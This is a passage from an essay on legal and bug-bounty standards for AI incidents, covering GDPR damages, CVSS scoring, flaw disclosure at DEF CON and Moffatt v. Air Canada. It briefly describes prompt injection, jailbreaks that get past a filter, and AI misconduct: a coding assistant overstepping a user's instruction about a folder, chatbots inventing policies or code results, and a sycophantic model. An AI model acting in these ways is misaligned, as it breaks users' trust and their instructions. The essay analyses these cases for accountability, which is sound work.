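The 6,332 plaintiffs also argued that TransUnion could have sent out their reports at any moment. Kavanaugh answered that a sufficiently serious and imminent risk can justify a court order to prevent the harm, but that the risk alone can't justify damages. In his example, a woman who gets home safely after driving just ahead of a reckless driver has no grounds to sue. These plaintiffs hadn't shown that they knew about the alerts, and Kavanaugh wrote that many of them would have learned of their "injury" from the compensation cheque. The Court therefore left open whether distress about a known risk could be enough.

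The note-taking app's customer would probably lose under this reasoning. The majority cited with approval two earlier cases in which subscribers sued cable companies for keeping personal data that the law required them to delete. Both suits failed because nobody had disclosed the data.

### The dissent, and what standing is for

Justice Thomas, joined by the three liberal justices, argued that the majority had misread history. For centuries, courts had required proof of damage when someone sued over a duty owed to the whole community, but not when a person sued over a violation of his private rights. A landowner could sue a trespasser who had done no damage, and the first American copyright law let authors sue without showing any financial loss. TransUnion owed its legal duties to individual consumers, so Thomas thought that violating those duties was enough of an injury for the consumers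 to sue.

Justice Thomas also argued that the majority was wrong by its own standard. TransUnion had sent false alerts about nearly 25% of the group in just seven months, and he asked what percentage would be enough if that wasn't. In a separate dissent, Justice Kagan asked why it was speculative to think that a company that sells credit reports would sell one.

Thomas's approach could help with broken expectations outside privacy. In an earlier opinion in *Spokeo*, he listed property and contract rights among the private rights that courts traditionally protected without proof of further damage. The coding assistant that rewrites a folder it agreed to leave alone, and then restores the files, resembles a trespasser who repairs any damage before leaving. Its user would still need to show that the provider violated one of her legal rights, but she might not need to show a loss.

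The majority's view is the law in federal courts, but it is a poor guide to which events count as AI incidents. The parties assumed for the case that TransUnion had broken the law in handling all 8,185 files, and the Court had to decide who could sue. Kavanaugh's main concern was the separation of powers. If Congress could let uninjured people sue, he reasoned, private plaintiffs would take over the government's job of deciding which violations to pursue. That concern gives a regulator or a database editor no reason to ignore the 6,332 people who could not sue. Private lawsuits also remain possible in some states, because state courts don't have to follow the federal standing rules.

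### Compensation in the European Union

Under Article 82 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), anyone who suffers "material or non-material damage" because of an infringement has a right to compensation.

In the leading case, the Austrian postal service (Österreichische Post) used an algorithm to estimate people's political sympathies from social and demographic data. It associated one man with a party he didn't support. The company hadn't shared this with anyone else, but the man was upset and felt exposed, and he sought €1,000 in compensation. In May 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in case C-300/21 that a claimant must prove both an infringement and damage caused by it. The damage doesn't have to reach any minimum level of seriousness.

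The man's position was close to that of the 6,332 class members in TransUnion, since a company had stored a false and unwelcome label that no outsider had seen. An American federal court would probably find that he had suffered no concrete injury. Under the CJEU's ruling, his feelings about the label could count as an injury if he proved them.

In November 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that even a brief loss of control over personal data can be damage, without any misuse or other noticeable consequence. Strangers had used Facebook's contact-search function to match phone numbers with profiles, and data on about 533 million users appeared online in 2021. The court suggested that about €100 might be appropriate compensation for the loss of control.

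The EU's own courts have continued in this direction:

- In January 2025, the General Court, which ranks below the CJEU, ordered the European Commission to pay a man €400. As Wery (2025), in *L’arroseur arrosé*, explains, the Commission had offered a Facebook login that caused a transfer of data to the United States. According to Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg GDPR judgments from EU courts in 2025*, this was the first time an EU court had recognised such damages for an unlawful data transfer, and an appeal followed.
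- The CJEU's *IP v Quirin Privatbank AG* (2025) is about a bank employee who mistakenly sent a job applicant's details to an outsider. The applicant felt humiliated because the message revealed his failed salary negotiations. heise's *Job application data breach* reports that worry, anger or a feeling of lost control can count as damage if the claimant proves it, and that the degree of the bank's fault doesn't affect the amount.
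- In the CJEU's *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026), a man signed up for an optician's newsletter, asked to see his data and claimed compensation when the company refused. The court confirmed that loss of control counts, and so does uncertainty about whether a company has processed one's data. The claimant must have really suffered it, though, and can't recover if he gave the company his data in order to create a claim.

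Awards are usually small unless more serious harm follows. JD Supra's *GCEU Awards €50,000 in Non‑Material Damages for Unlawful OLAF Data Disclosure* describes a much larger award against the EU over a disclosure by its anti-fraud office. The claimant had lost the offer of a professorship and had medical evidence of harm to their health. This case and the Facebook login case both fall under separate liability rules for EU institutions, so they are only indirect evidence of what a private company would have to pay.

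At least one judge would apparently go beyond the case law. After a cyberattack on Latvia's Road Traffic Safety Directorate, the CJEU judge Ineta Ziemele said on television that all 1.2 million people affected had a right to compensation, as Daily Baltic's *EU judge says CSDD data breach victims deserve compensation* (2026) reports. She argued that names and identity numbers are part of a person's identity, so the theft had already harmed them and they needn't wait for anyone to misuse the data. Her view, given in an interview rather than a ruling, is hard to reconcile with the requirement that each claimant prove damage. Compensating everyone at the German figure of €100 each would cost €120 million.

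That requirement leaves a gap because people can't worry about a recording they believe no longer exists. The app's customer would have no negative feelings to prove until she discovered that the company had kept hers. The German approach might help because it treats the loss of control itself as damage. But the Facebook data was all over the internet, and it is less clear that a company takes away someone's control merely by storing her data for too long. In any case, the customer can't bring a claim until she knows the company still has the recording.

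### When a company must report a data breach

The GDPR requires companies to disclose some personal data breaches whether or not anyone has suffered damage yet. Under Article 33, a company that discovers a breach must notify the regulator, within 72 hours if feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. Article 34 generally requires the company to tell the people affected only if the breach is likely to create a high risk for them. Neither article sets a minimum number of people affected.

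A judge awards damages for harm a person has already suffered, but a company deciding whether to report a breach has to consider harm that might follow. It may have to report the loss of a laptop full of medical records even if nobody ever opens the files, because somebody plausibly could. Companies must also keep an internal record of every personal data breach, including those too minor to report. This is a useful model for handling broken expectations that nobody outside a company can see.

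In November 2025, the European Commission proposed narrowing the duty to notify regulators of breaches. Its package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, would require notification only where a breach is likely to cause a high risk, the standard that already applies to telling the people affected. It would also extend the deadline to 96 hours. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must both approve the proposal before it can change the GDPR. If they did, regulators would hear about fewer minor breaches and would have less chance to check companies' judgements of risk.

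A bigger limitation here is that the GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, among other things. If the note-taking app keeps recordings because its makers designed it to, there has been no breach of security. The company may be breaking other parts of the GDPR, but it probably has no duty to notify anyone under these two articles.

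### The shared ChatGPT conversations

These tests lead to different results in a case from the summer of 2025. ChatGPT users who created a link to share a conversation could also tick a box to make the chat "discoverable", and smaller text underneath explained that it could then appear in web searches. At the end of July, the magazine Fast Company reported that a simple Google search turned up nearly 4,500 of these conversations. The pages didn't show account names, but some users had typed in details that could identify them, and some had discussed their health or relationships.

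OpenAI removed the option within about a day of the report and began working with search engines to remove the results. Its head of information security, Dane Stuckey, said the feature had given people too many opportunities to share things by accident.

OpenAI had kept its promise, since the text on the screen described what would happen. It is harder to say whether it broke a reasonable expectation. Some people surely wanted an audience, and nobody has published figures on how many misunderstood the box. But a person sending a link to a friend could easily take "discoverable" to mean that the friend can open it, and Stuckey's explanation suggests that the mistake was common enough for the company to take it seriously.

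Citron and Solove would see a user who misunderstood the box as a good example of someone whose choice didn't match her preferences, but they would have to consider the design of the screen, not only broken promises. On Calo's view, she suffered subjective harm when she learned that strangers might be reading her conversation, and would suffer objective harm if, say, an employer used it against her.

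The user would have a better chance of standing in an American court than most of the 6,332 class members in TransUnion v. Ramirez whose credit files were never sent to third parties, because her conversation was exposed outside the company. The Supreme Court lists the disclosure of private information among the harms that courts have traditionally recognised. She might still have to show that somebody had read the conversation and could tell it was hers. OpenAI could also make the obvious defence on the merits that she consented by ticking the box.

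Under the GDPR, the tick would matter at two points. A claimant would first need to show an infringement, perhaps by arguing that the small text was too unclear for her to give informed consent. OpenAI could answer that the box was unticked by default, which the GDPR's rules on default settings would favour. If she won that argument, she could prove loss of control fairly easily, but OpenAI could still say that she had caused it herself. *Brillen Rottler* doesn't settle this, because it dealt with someone who allegedly set out to create a claim, not someone who misread a label. A friend or patient whom a user had described in a conversation would be in a stronger position, because they never ticked the box.

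Breach notification rules probably didn't apply, because the feature worked as OpenAI designed it. If a software bug had published the same 4,500 conversations, the company would normally have had 72 hours to report the breach to a European regulator.

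## How do bug-severity frameworks rate unexpected behaviour?

Bug-severity frameworks mostly ignore unexpected behaviour unless an attacker could use it against someone else. They may give a very high rating to a flaw that could make an assistant leak one customer's notes to another, even before anyone is harmed, but they usually don't rate an assistant's failure to follow its own user's instructions. Flaw disclosure, a newer approach, comes much closer to assessing whether a system did what people were entitled to expect, but it depends on the company having written down what the system is for.

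### What a severity rating is for

Microsoft's security staff use a published severity table to decide which bugs in its online services to fix first. Even with such a table, reviewers can receive more reports than they can handle. In October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding defects, because invalid AI-generated submissions had overwhelmed the reviewers (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*).

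Engineers rate a bug by what somebody could do with it, whereas editors of incident databases ask what has already happened. The engineers' approach could suit broken expectations in one respect, because a user wouldn't have to show that she lost anything. But most broken expectations have no attacker, and *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points out that conventional security reporting assumes a malicious attacker who exploits a weakness and a system operator who suffers for it. Reports about AI harm more often start from a failure of the model itself, such as a biased or invented answer.

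### One set of notes, two scores

The most widely used rating method is the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (CVSS) from FIRST, a US non-profit organisation. The current version, 4.0, scores each security weakness from 0 to 10.

The basic score combines two groups of measures. Five of them describe how easy an attack would be, such as whether the attacker needs an account or has to trick the victim into clicking something. The other six describe the damage, and Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* lists three possible values for each: High, Low and None. They cover three kinds of loss:

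- **Confidentiality:** someone reads information they have no authority to see.
- **Integrity:** someone alters information or makes it untrustworthy.
- **Availability:** people who need the system can't use it.

A scorer rates each loss twice, once for the system that contains the weakness and once for any other systems that the attack affects.

Suppose a user keeps private notes in an app with an AI assistant, which has agreed to her request never to bring up her notes about her divorce. In one case, the assistant quotes those notes to her while she is alone. In another, a stranger on the internet can get the assistant to hand over the same notes without an account, special preparation or any action by the user.

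| | Only the user sees her notes | A stranger can read them |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | None | High |
| Integrity | None | None |
| Availability | None | None |
| Effects on other systems | None | None |
| CVSS 4.0 base score | 0.0 | 8.7 |

The first case scores zero because the user is entitled to read her own notes. A security engineer would probably not call it a vulnerability. The second case is near the top of the "High" band (7.0 to 8.9). If the stranger needed an ordinary account, the score would fall to 7.1. If he needed no account but got only random fragments, a scorer would probably rate the loss of confidentiality as Low, giving 6.9.

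These scores don't depend on whether a stranger has ever read the notes. Unless the scorer has better information, the calculation uses the worst-case value for the threat. A weakness can therefore score 8.7 even if nobody has exploited it, while an event that actually upset the user scores nothing.

The note-taking app that secretly keeps recordings would also score zero, as long as no outsider could reach them. A scorer could record a loss of integrity if an attacker tricked the coding assistant into rewriting a folder. But the first five measures describe an attack, so they would not apply if the assistant rewrote the folder unprompted.

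CVSS has no measure for broken promises or for the number of people affected. A weakness that exposes the notes of 50 people can get the same basic score as one that exposes the notes of 50 million. Some optional measures cover other matters, including whether a system recovers by itself and whether someone could be physically injured, but these "supplemental" measures don't change the score. (An organisation can separately raise the score for its own use of a system if a failure there could injure people.)

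Microsoft's older DREAD scheme rated bugs partly by how many users they affected. The name stands for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Microsoft's 2003 guide *Improving Web Application Security* gives each of these one to three points and rates a total of 12 or more as high risk. A bug that leaked only trivial information could reach 13 if it was easy to find, reproduce and exploit, and affected everybody. Microsoft had dropped the scheme by 2008, largely because people scored the same bug very differently.

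One attempt to adapt severity scoring to AI is the *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)* from OWASP, a software security non-profit. It focuses on language models and cloud AI services. Its stated aim is to quantify the security risks of AI systems, which is the same kind of problem CVSS addresses. A better score for those risks would still not show how to rate an assistant that breaks a promise to its user.

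### Does anyone else have to be affected?

The companies' own rules are more specific about this than CVSS. Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems covers prompt injection, in which someone inserts instructions into a model's input, for example by hiding them in a document it will read. The rating is Critical if the attacker can steal another user's data or take privileged actions on her behalf without her doing anything, and Important if she has to click something first.

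A separate entry covers attackers who extract what other users have typed into a model. Microsoft rates this Important if the text is confidential and Low if it is general or public. The case of the stranger who reads the divorce notes could therefore get any of three ratings, depending on how he gets access to them and how Microsoft classifies them. No equivalent entry covers an assistant that shows a user her own notes against her wishes.

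Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* pays between $250 and $30,000 for weaknesses in the company's AI assistant, but typically pays nothing for prompt injections that have no security impact on anyone except the attacker. Its list of exclusions also includes cases in which the model presents made-up output as the result of running a user's code. This clearly breaks the user's expectation, but it doesn't give anyone access to someone else's data.

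Google launched a dedicated bounty for its AI products in October 2025, with similar priorities. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the top standard reward of $20,000 is for attacks that modify a victim's account or data in a flagship product, such as the Gemini app. Leaks of sensitive data can earn up to $15,000. SecurityWeek lists prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues as out of scope, but this seems to apply only where the sole result is bad content. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts three of Google's four categories of prompt attack as in scope.

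Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which covered AI before the new bounty, had already excluded misleading or factually incorrect content generated "in your own session". The rules listed jailbreaks and hallucinations as examples.

The exclusion makes sense for jailbreaks. Someone who persuades a chatbot to swear at him has got what he wanted, and a company shouldn't have to pay him for it. (Dangerous instructions are different, since he could use them against other people.) But a sincere user who gets a false answer to an ordinary question is also alone in her session. The rule excludes her case too because it depends on whether the behaviour affects anyone else, and she is often the only person let down.

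### Where complaints about content go

Both companies still want to hear about bad content, but they direct reports of it elsewhere. Microsoft accepts them through its security researchers' portal, where the reporter selects "AI derived harm". Staff decide whether each report is in scope for investigation and give it no severity rating. They consider how detailed the model's response was, whether the information was already available and how the user interacted with the system.

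Microsoft's list of content categories includes hate speech, self-harm and unfair treatment of particular groups. Some broken expectations could fit these categories, but many don't. The category for false information requires an "intent to deceive or manipulate public understanding", which would exclude the Cursor support bot's invented login policy. The self-harm category could cover the worst replies from the flattering GPT-4o update, but not the flattery itself. Microsoft says the list isn't exhaustive and invites reports about other harms to society, so it might accept some reports that don't fit these definitions.

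Google directs content complaints to the feedback buttons in its products. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, explain that the buttons capture details such as the model version and the user's context, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. This is reasonable, since a screenshot of one strange answer is hard to investigate.

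Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) tried Google's feedback buttons and criticised them in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it "Offensive/Unsafe" or "Took a harmful action", but gets no acknowledgement and can't track what happens next. This is clearly inadequate for reporting serious jailbreaks, which were their concern, but a thumbs-down is probably enough for a false answer about train times. However, only the company then knows how often users complain, and companies can misread such ratings, as OpenAI did when it trained the flattering version of GPT-4o partly on them.

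Barton-Cooper and Gleave also complain that companies grade the severity of jailbreaks themselves, often by unpublished rules. A jailbreak that one developer treats as very serious may be of little concern to another. Anthropic, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has published a shared severity framework, but it covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks.

The division between security bugs and other problems is common. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI problems, including four run by AI developers. Three of those four, run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, accept only vulnerabilities. The fourth, also run by OpenAI, takes reports of unsafe content. All four have a narrower scope than the AI Incident Database, which accepts hazards, vulnerabilities and all kinds of incident.

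### Flaws instead of vulnerabilities

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, define a "flaw" as unexpected model behaviour "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design", whether or not it affects security. The intent is what the developer says the system is for and how well it should perform. The scope sets its limits, including known problems that the developer doesn't plan to fix soon. Both belong in the model card, a document that describes a model and its proper uses.

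This is the closest any of these frameworks comes to an expectation test. A system has a flaw if its behaviour doesn't match what its developer wrote about it, even without an attacker, stolen data or financial loss. Cattell and colleagues wanted a way to report problems such as demographic bias, which often fall outside the standard definition of a vulnerability.

One bad answer usually isn't a problem in itself because, as Cattell and colleagues stress, everyone expects machine-learning systems to make mistakes. In their spam-filter example, a developer learns very little from one email that slips through, and even thousands of missed emails may not matter much. A report of an easy way to get any email past the filter is far more useful. But a developer may consider some outputs so unacceptable that a single one is a problem.

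A good model card gives reporters performance claims they can test. In one of the paper's examples, a malware detector has a documented false alarm rate of 0.001 for each large customer, or one in every 1,000 harmless files. A single false alarm gives a customer no grounds for complaint, but 50 in a fair sample of 10,000 harmless files would show that her rate is five times the documented one.

Cattell and colleagues describe how a company would handle a report:

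1. The reporter submits examples of the behaviour and argues that they contradict the model card.
2. The company checks whether the examples support the claim. It can reject them as a biased sample or ask for more data.
3. If the examples hold up, the company decides whether the behaviour is within the documented scope and violates the documented intent.
4. A reporter whose claim fails can appeal to independent adjudicators, who may examine confidential data from the company.

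*Building Trust* (2024) adds that a neutral body could give each confirmed problem a number, as the CVE catalogue does for security weaknesses.

The flattering GPT-4o update would be an excellent candidate. OpenAI's published Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, and the updated model was generally sycophantic, so a reporter could have collected plenty of examples without finding anyone it had injured. The coding assistant that rewrites a folder is a harder case because it promised to leave the folder alone in a chat with one user, and that promise isn't part of the model card. That user would need a document that says the assistant follows such instructions, and evidence that it regularly doesn't.

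### The DEF CON flaw bounty

In August 2024, the organisers of an event at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, tried out flaw disclosure. Participants looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and WildGuard, a filter meant to stop harmful requests and answers. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) says that 495 people took part over two days and submitted 200 flaw reports.

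The organisers wrote a model card with deliberately unachievable claims, including that OLMo supported all common uses of a language model. Participants then looked for behaviour that contradicted it. A panel from the Allen Institute and UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation, judged whether each reported problem was important, whether the evidence supported it and whether it violated the documentation. A report of an unimportant problem therefore failed even if the behaviour contradicted the model card.

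Most of the trouble came from participants and the panel having different standards of proof. Many participants were used to security bounties, where one successful break-in proves that a weakness exists. They submitted single prompts that got past the filter, but the panel wanted evidence of systematic failure. The panel sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because they showed an example of a known kind of failure.

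During the first day, the panel introduced a $50 prize for interesting single prompts and kept a $500 prize for systematic failures. Participants then mass-produced jailbreaks, and by the end of the day the panel had stopped paying $50 for them. This supports Google's doubts about paying for content problems one at a time. But the small prizes also kept people participating. One security engineer, at first frustrated by the rejections, learned to document general failures and won $2,350, including a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work.

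The panel paid out $7,400 of the $10,000 available. McGregor and colleagues don't give the number of accepted reports, but the money left after the bonus was only enough for 12 prizes of $500, so at most 6% of the reports can have earned the full $500.

Most participants attacked the filter, and the panel couldn't judge their reports by statistics alone. It also had to decide which outputs were harmful, which sometimes depended on why a user wanted the information or which country's customs applied. The panel found that the organisers had connected WildGuard more permissively than expected. When the filter detected a harmful request, it prompted OLMo to refuse rather than inserting a guaranteed refusal. McGregor and colleagues conclude that documentation should describe the performance of the whole system, since users can't learn how the combination will behave from a card for the model alone.

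Because the card's broad claims seemed to include legal advice, a policy researcher showed that OLMo readily gave it, sometimes with invented information. This was much closer to an ordinary user's problem than a jailbreak was. The panel agreed that the card needed to change and added a statement that the model wasn't suitable for legal advice.

The event showed that outsiders can prove some flaws under a demanding standard, at least when they have an on-site help desk. It was a weaker test of fairness because the developer's own safety staff and their partners made the decisions. Volunteers helped participants argue their cases, but they weren't the independent adjudicators Cattell and colleagues had proposed.

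### When the documentation is vague

Nobody can prove that a model departed from a purpose its developer never stated. McGregor and colleagues accept this objection to flaw disclosure, so they had to produce a new model card before the event. Cattell and colleagues contrast Meta's extensive card for Llama 2 with the French company Mistral's card for a base model meant for other developers to build on. Mistral's card was too incomplete for the flaw disclosure process to work.

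This gives companies a bad incentive to promise less so that people can find fewer flaws. They can also remove a flaw by changing the promise. After the legal advice report, the panel corrected the documentation rather than the model. McGregor and colleagues argue that the warning makes responsible users much less likely to repeat the mistakes of lawyers who filed invented cases in court. That may be true of people who read model cards, but a lawyer who doesn't would get the same invented cases as before. Other OLMo documentation had already ruled out legal advice, but the organisers hadn't shown it to the participants.

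Cattell and colleagues' first remedy is to require fuller documentation of the entire system, with a clear statement of purpose and as many precise performance measures as possible. They admit that this is difficult because model cards have no standard format. Another problem is that a company could comply by writing a long list of exclusions.

Under the proposal's "common use" clause, a task would become part of a general-purpose model's documented purpose if enough people used the model for it, even if the developer never planned for that use. Regular reviews would check for new uses, and people could then report flaws in them. If a chatbot's customers widely used it for medical questions, the company couldn't avoid flaw reports just by never mentioning medicine. The proposal leaves the required number of users or deployments blank, and it doesn't specify whether a company could still opt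 out with an explicit disclaimer.

The independent adjudicators would help with cases that the documents don't settle. They could recommend changing a model card, or decide that a problem deserves public disclosure even though it falls outside the stated scope. Companies would no longer make the final decision, but the adjudicators would need another basis for deciding when the model card didn't cover a problem.

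McGregor and colleagues suggest that developers could list the uses they support and treat all others as unsupported. Safety engineers often work this way, gathering evidence that a system is safe for a specific job. Such a list would make the documentation much clearer, but it would give users fewer grounds for complaint, and it is a poor fit for products that companies advertise as able to help with almost anything. McGregor and colleagues think the best solution is probably to combine the list with explicit exclusions.

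Longpre and colleagues use a looser definition in FLARE-AI, their reporting tool, which can send one report to several developers and databases. They define a flaw as something that allows the violation of an "explicit or implicit policy" on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Under this definition, the user of the coding assistant could report the rewritten folder even if no document mentioned folders. The recipient would have to decide what the company's policy implied, which is close to deciding what an ordinary user could reasonably expect.

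## Whose expectations set the standard?

An incident rule should probably be based on what a reasonable member of the system's actual audience would expect. Using the particular user's expectations would mean accepting eccentric ones, while using those of an average member of the public might assume more knowledge of chatbots than a child has. American consumer protection law comes closest to this standard, but other legal tests of what people may expect give different results for AI.

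### Four legal tests

In *Katz v. United States* (1967), the US Supreme Court ruled that FBI agents carried out a search when they recorded a man's calls with a device on the outside of a public phone booth. Justice Harlan's concurring opinion, which the National Constitution Center reproduces, turned the ruling into a two-part test. The person must have shown "an actual (subjective) expectation of privacy", and it must be "one that society is prepared to recognize as 'reasonable'". According to the encyclopedia entry *Reasonable Expectation of Privacy*, lower courts and eventually the Supreme Court came to rely on Harlan's version.

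A claimant therefore has to meet both her own standard and society's. The first requirement is a poor fit for AI incidents. Someone who never wondered whether her note-taking app deletes recordings has shown no expectation either way, so she would fail the test however badly the company behaved. The test also restricts only the government.

The FTC judges deception by how reasonable consumers would understand a practice, not by what a particular customer had in mind. Under the policy statement that the FTC (1983) sent to Congress, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a "consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances" about something that matters to their choices. Nobody has to prove that it fooled a particular customer, and misleading "a significant minority" of reasonable consumers is enough. But a company isn't responsible for every misunderstanding. The FTC quotes a 1963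 decision to show that calling American-made pastry "Danish" isn't deceptive just because a "few misguided souls" believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

If a company aims its advertising at a particular group, such as children, the elderly or the terminally ill, the FTC considers how an ordinary member of that group would understand it. The same applies to experts, so the FTC would judge a drug advertisement for doctors by what doctors know.

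European product liability law defines a defect in terms very close to a broken expectation. Under Article 7 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a product is defective if it is less safe than "a person is entitled to expect" or than the law requires. The directive covers software and applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's presentation, its foreseeable uses, its ability to keep learning and the specific needs of its intended users. The 2022 proposal, in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, referred to the safety that "the public at large" is entitled to expect. The final wording sounds more personal, but "entitled" still rules out a test based on one buyer's own expectations.

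This directive is about safety and provides compensation only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that people don't use for work. It might help someone whose coding assistant destroys her family photos, but almost certainly not if the assistant rewrote a folder and then restored everything.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act covers a much narrower expectation. Providers must ensure that people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", in the wording that the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) give 2 August 2026 as the date from which Article 50 applies. (The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) notes a later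 deadline of 2 December 2026, but it was only for the separate duty to mark AI-generated content, and only for systems already on the market.)

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that the Commission interprets the exception restrictively, although it could seem generous to companies because a circumspect person sounds hard to fool. Neither a vague reference to an "assistant" nor a line in the terms and conditions counts as telling people.

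The tests give very different results if a contractor listens to a recorded medical appointment, as the note-taking app's small print allows.

| Test | Whose view counts | Does it help the user? |
|---|---|---|
| *Katz* | The user's own, then society's | No, because the listener doesn't work for the government |
| FTC deception test | A reasonable member of the app's audience | Probably, if the app gave the impression that recordings were private |
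| EU product liability | A person "entitled to expect" safety | Only if the listening causes a listed kind of damage, such as a recognised psychological illness |
| Article 50 | A reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person | No, because it only concerns whether she knows she is dealing with AI |

Only the FTC's test clearly covers a broken expectation that causes no further loss, because the FTC considers consumers injured if they "would have chosen differently but for the deception". American courts have mostly rejected this idea in privacy cases.

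### Where expectations come from

Explicit promises are the easiest source of expectations to use. The FTC presumes that an express claim matters to customers, and a reviewer can compare a company's published documentation with what its system did. But a chatbot can respond in many ways that no document mentions.

Design and advertising also create expectations. The FTC looks at the overall impression, so a company can mislead people without writing a false sentence. This matters for chatbots because developers train them to sound polite and empathetic. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), a study of health information in ChatGPT's memory, describes how such language leads people to treat a chatbot as a confidant or a medical expert. They may then reveal sensitive details as if they were in a private therapy session, while the company stores and processes what they type. It seems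 fair to hold a company to an impression it chose to create.

A system's past behaviour can also justify an expectation. If a coding assistant has asked permission before every deletion for six months, its user has good reason to think it will ask next time. Past behaviour is weaker evidence than a promise because companies must be able to change their products. But they can usually announce a change in advance, which OpenAI didn't do with the update that made GPT-4o more flattering.

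The last source is the norms of the setting, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum explains through her theory of contextual integrity. On this view, privacy depends on whether information moves in a way that suits the social context, its roles and its rules. *Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion* (2026) contrasts this with treating privacy as secrecy alone. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, list five features of any exchange of information:

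- the type of data;
- the data subject, or whom the information is about;
- the sender;
- the recipient;
- the transmission principle, meaning the conditions under which the information moves, such as confidentiality or consent.

When a patient describes her symptoms to a doctor, she is the subject and the sender, the doctor is the recipient, and the transmission principle is medical confidentiality. If a contractor for a software company hears the same description, the recipient has changed and medical confidentiality probably no longer applies. The patient has lost something, even though she spoke freely and her symptoms were never a secret.

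Contextual integrity is harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot because the chatbot doesn't belong to one setting. The same person may use it for recipes and for counselling. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) studied people who use general-purpose chatbots for their mental health. Some of them assumed that doctor-patient confidentiality or HIPAA, the US health privacy law, protected their chats. HIPAA mainly binds healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, so these users were probably wrong about the law. They could still argue that a company that lets its product act like a counsellor should keep their chats confidential, as a counsellor would. The theory describes this disagreement clearly, but someone still has to decide which setting's norms apply.

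### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the site, which ruled out claims after the trip.

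Moffatt booked flights there and back and applied for the discount on 17 November. Air Canada refused. One of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out the link to the correct policy.

The case went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated it as a claim of negligent misrepresentation. For the claim to succeed, Air Canada had to have owed Moffatt a duty of care and carelessly given out misleading information, and Moffatt had to have reasonably relied on that information and suffered a loss as a result.

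Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He also saw no reason for customers to trust the bereavement page more than the chatbot, or to check one part of the site against another. The airline also tried to rely on its contract terms, but never gave the tribunal a copy.

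Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages. Interest of C$36.14 and C$125 in tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02. (The fares and taxes he lists actually give a difference of C$670.88, so two slips in the addition seem to have cost Moffatt C$20.)

The decision helps incident reviewers with a common situation, in which a company's own statements conflict. Air Canada couldn't defeat a reasonable expectation by pointing to a more accurate page elsewhere. It also didn't matter that Moffatt apparently knew the chatbot wasn't an employee. Telling users they are talking to an AI system, as Article 50 requires, doesn't by itself make it unreasonable to believe its answers.

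One small claim supports only limited conclusions, and the decision doesn't bind other courts. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and a company with a clear warning beside the chat box might do better. Moffatt also won because the false answer cost money. If Moffatt had opened the link before booking, the chatbot would still have broken the same expectation, but the tribunal would have had no damages to award.

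### What surveys can measure

The FTC accepts surveys as evidence of what consumers believe, and sometimes it needs them. It once dismissed a complaint about unmarked craft products on sale in Alaska because nobody had shown that buyers assumed Alaskans had made them by hand. Similar evidence now exists on what chatbot users think happens to their data.

Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025), in *Hoovered up as a data point*, surveyed 211 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least once a month. They showed participants a mock-up of a privacy settings page and asked what would happen if they opted out of having their chats used to train the company's models:

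- 54% gave the correct answer, that the company would stop using their data for training but the model would keep what it had already learned from it.
- 36% thought that opting out would also remove what the model had learned.
- 10% thought that it would have no effect.

Only 28.9% had known they could opt out, and 39.8% had heard that a company's staff might read people's chats. Almost half expected that deleting their chats would, within a few days, remove what the model had learned from them. According to Malki and colleagues, no company does this on a wide scale, because removing specific information from a trained model is still difficult.

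More than a third of users is surely a significant minority, but the FTC's test also requires that their belief be reasonable and that something the company did or left out be likely to produce it. A survey of how many people hold a belief doesn't establish whether it is reasonable. A switch labelled only "Chat history and training" might well mislead people, but a clear explanation underneath would make a complaint much harder to sustain.

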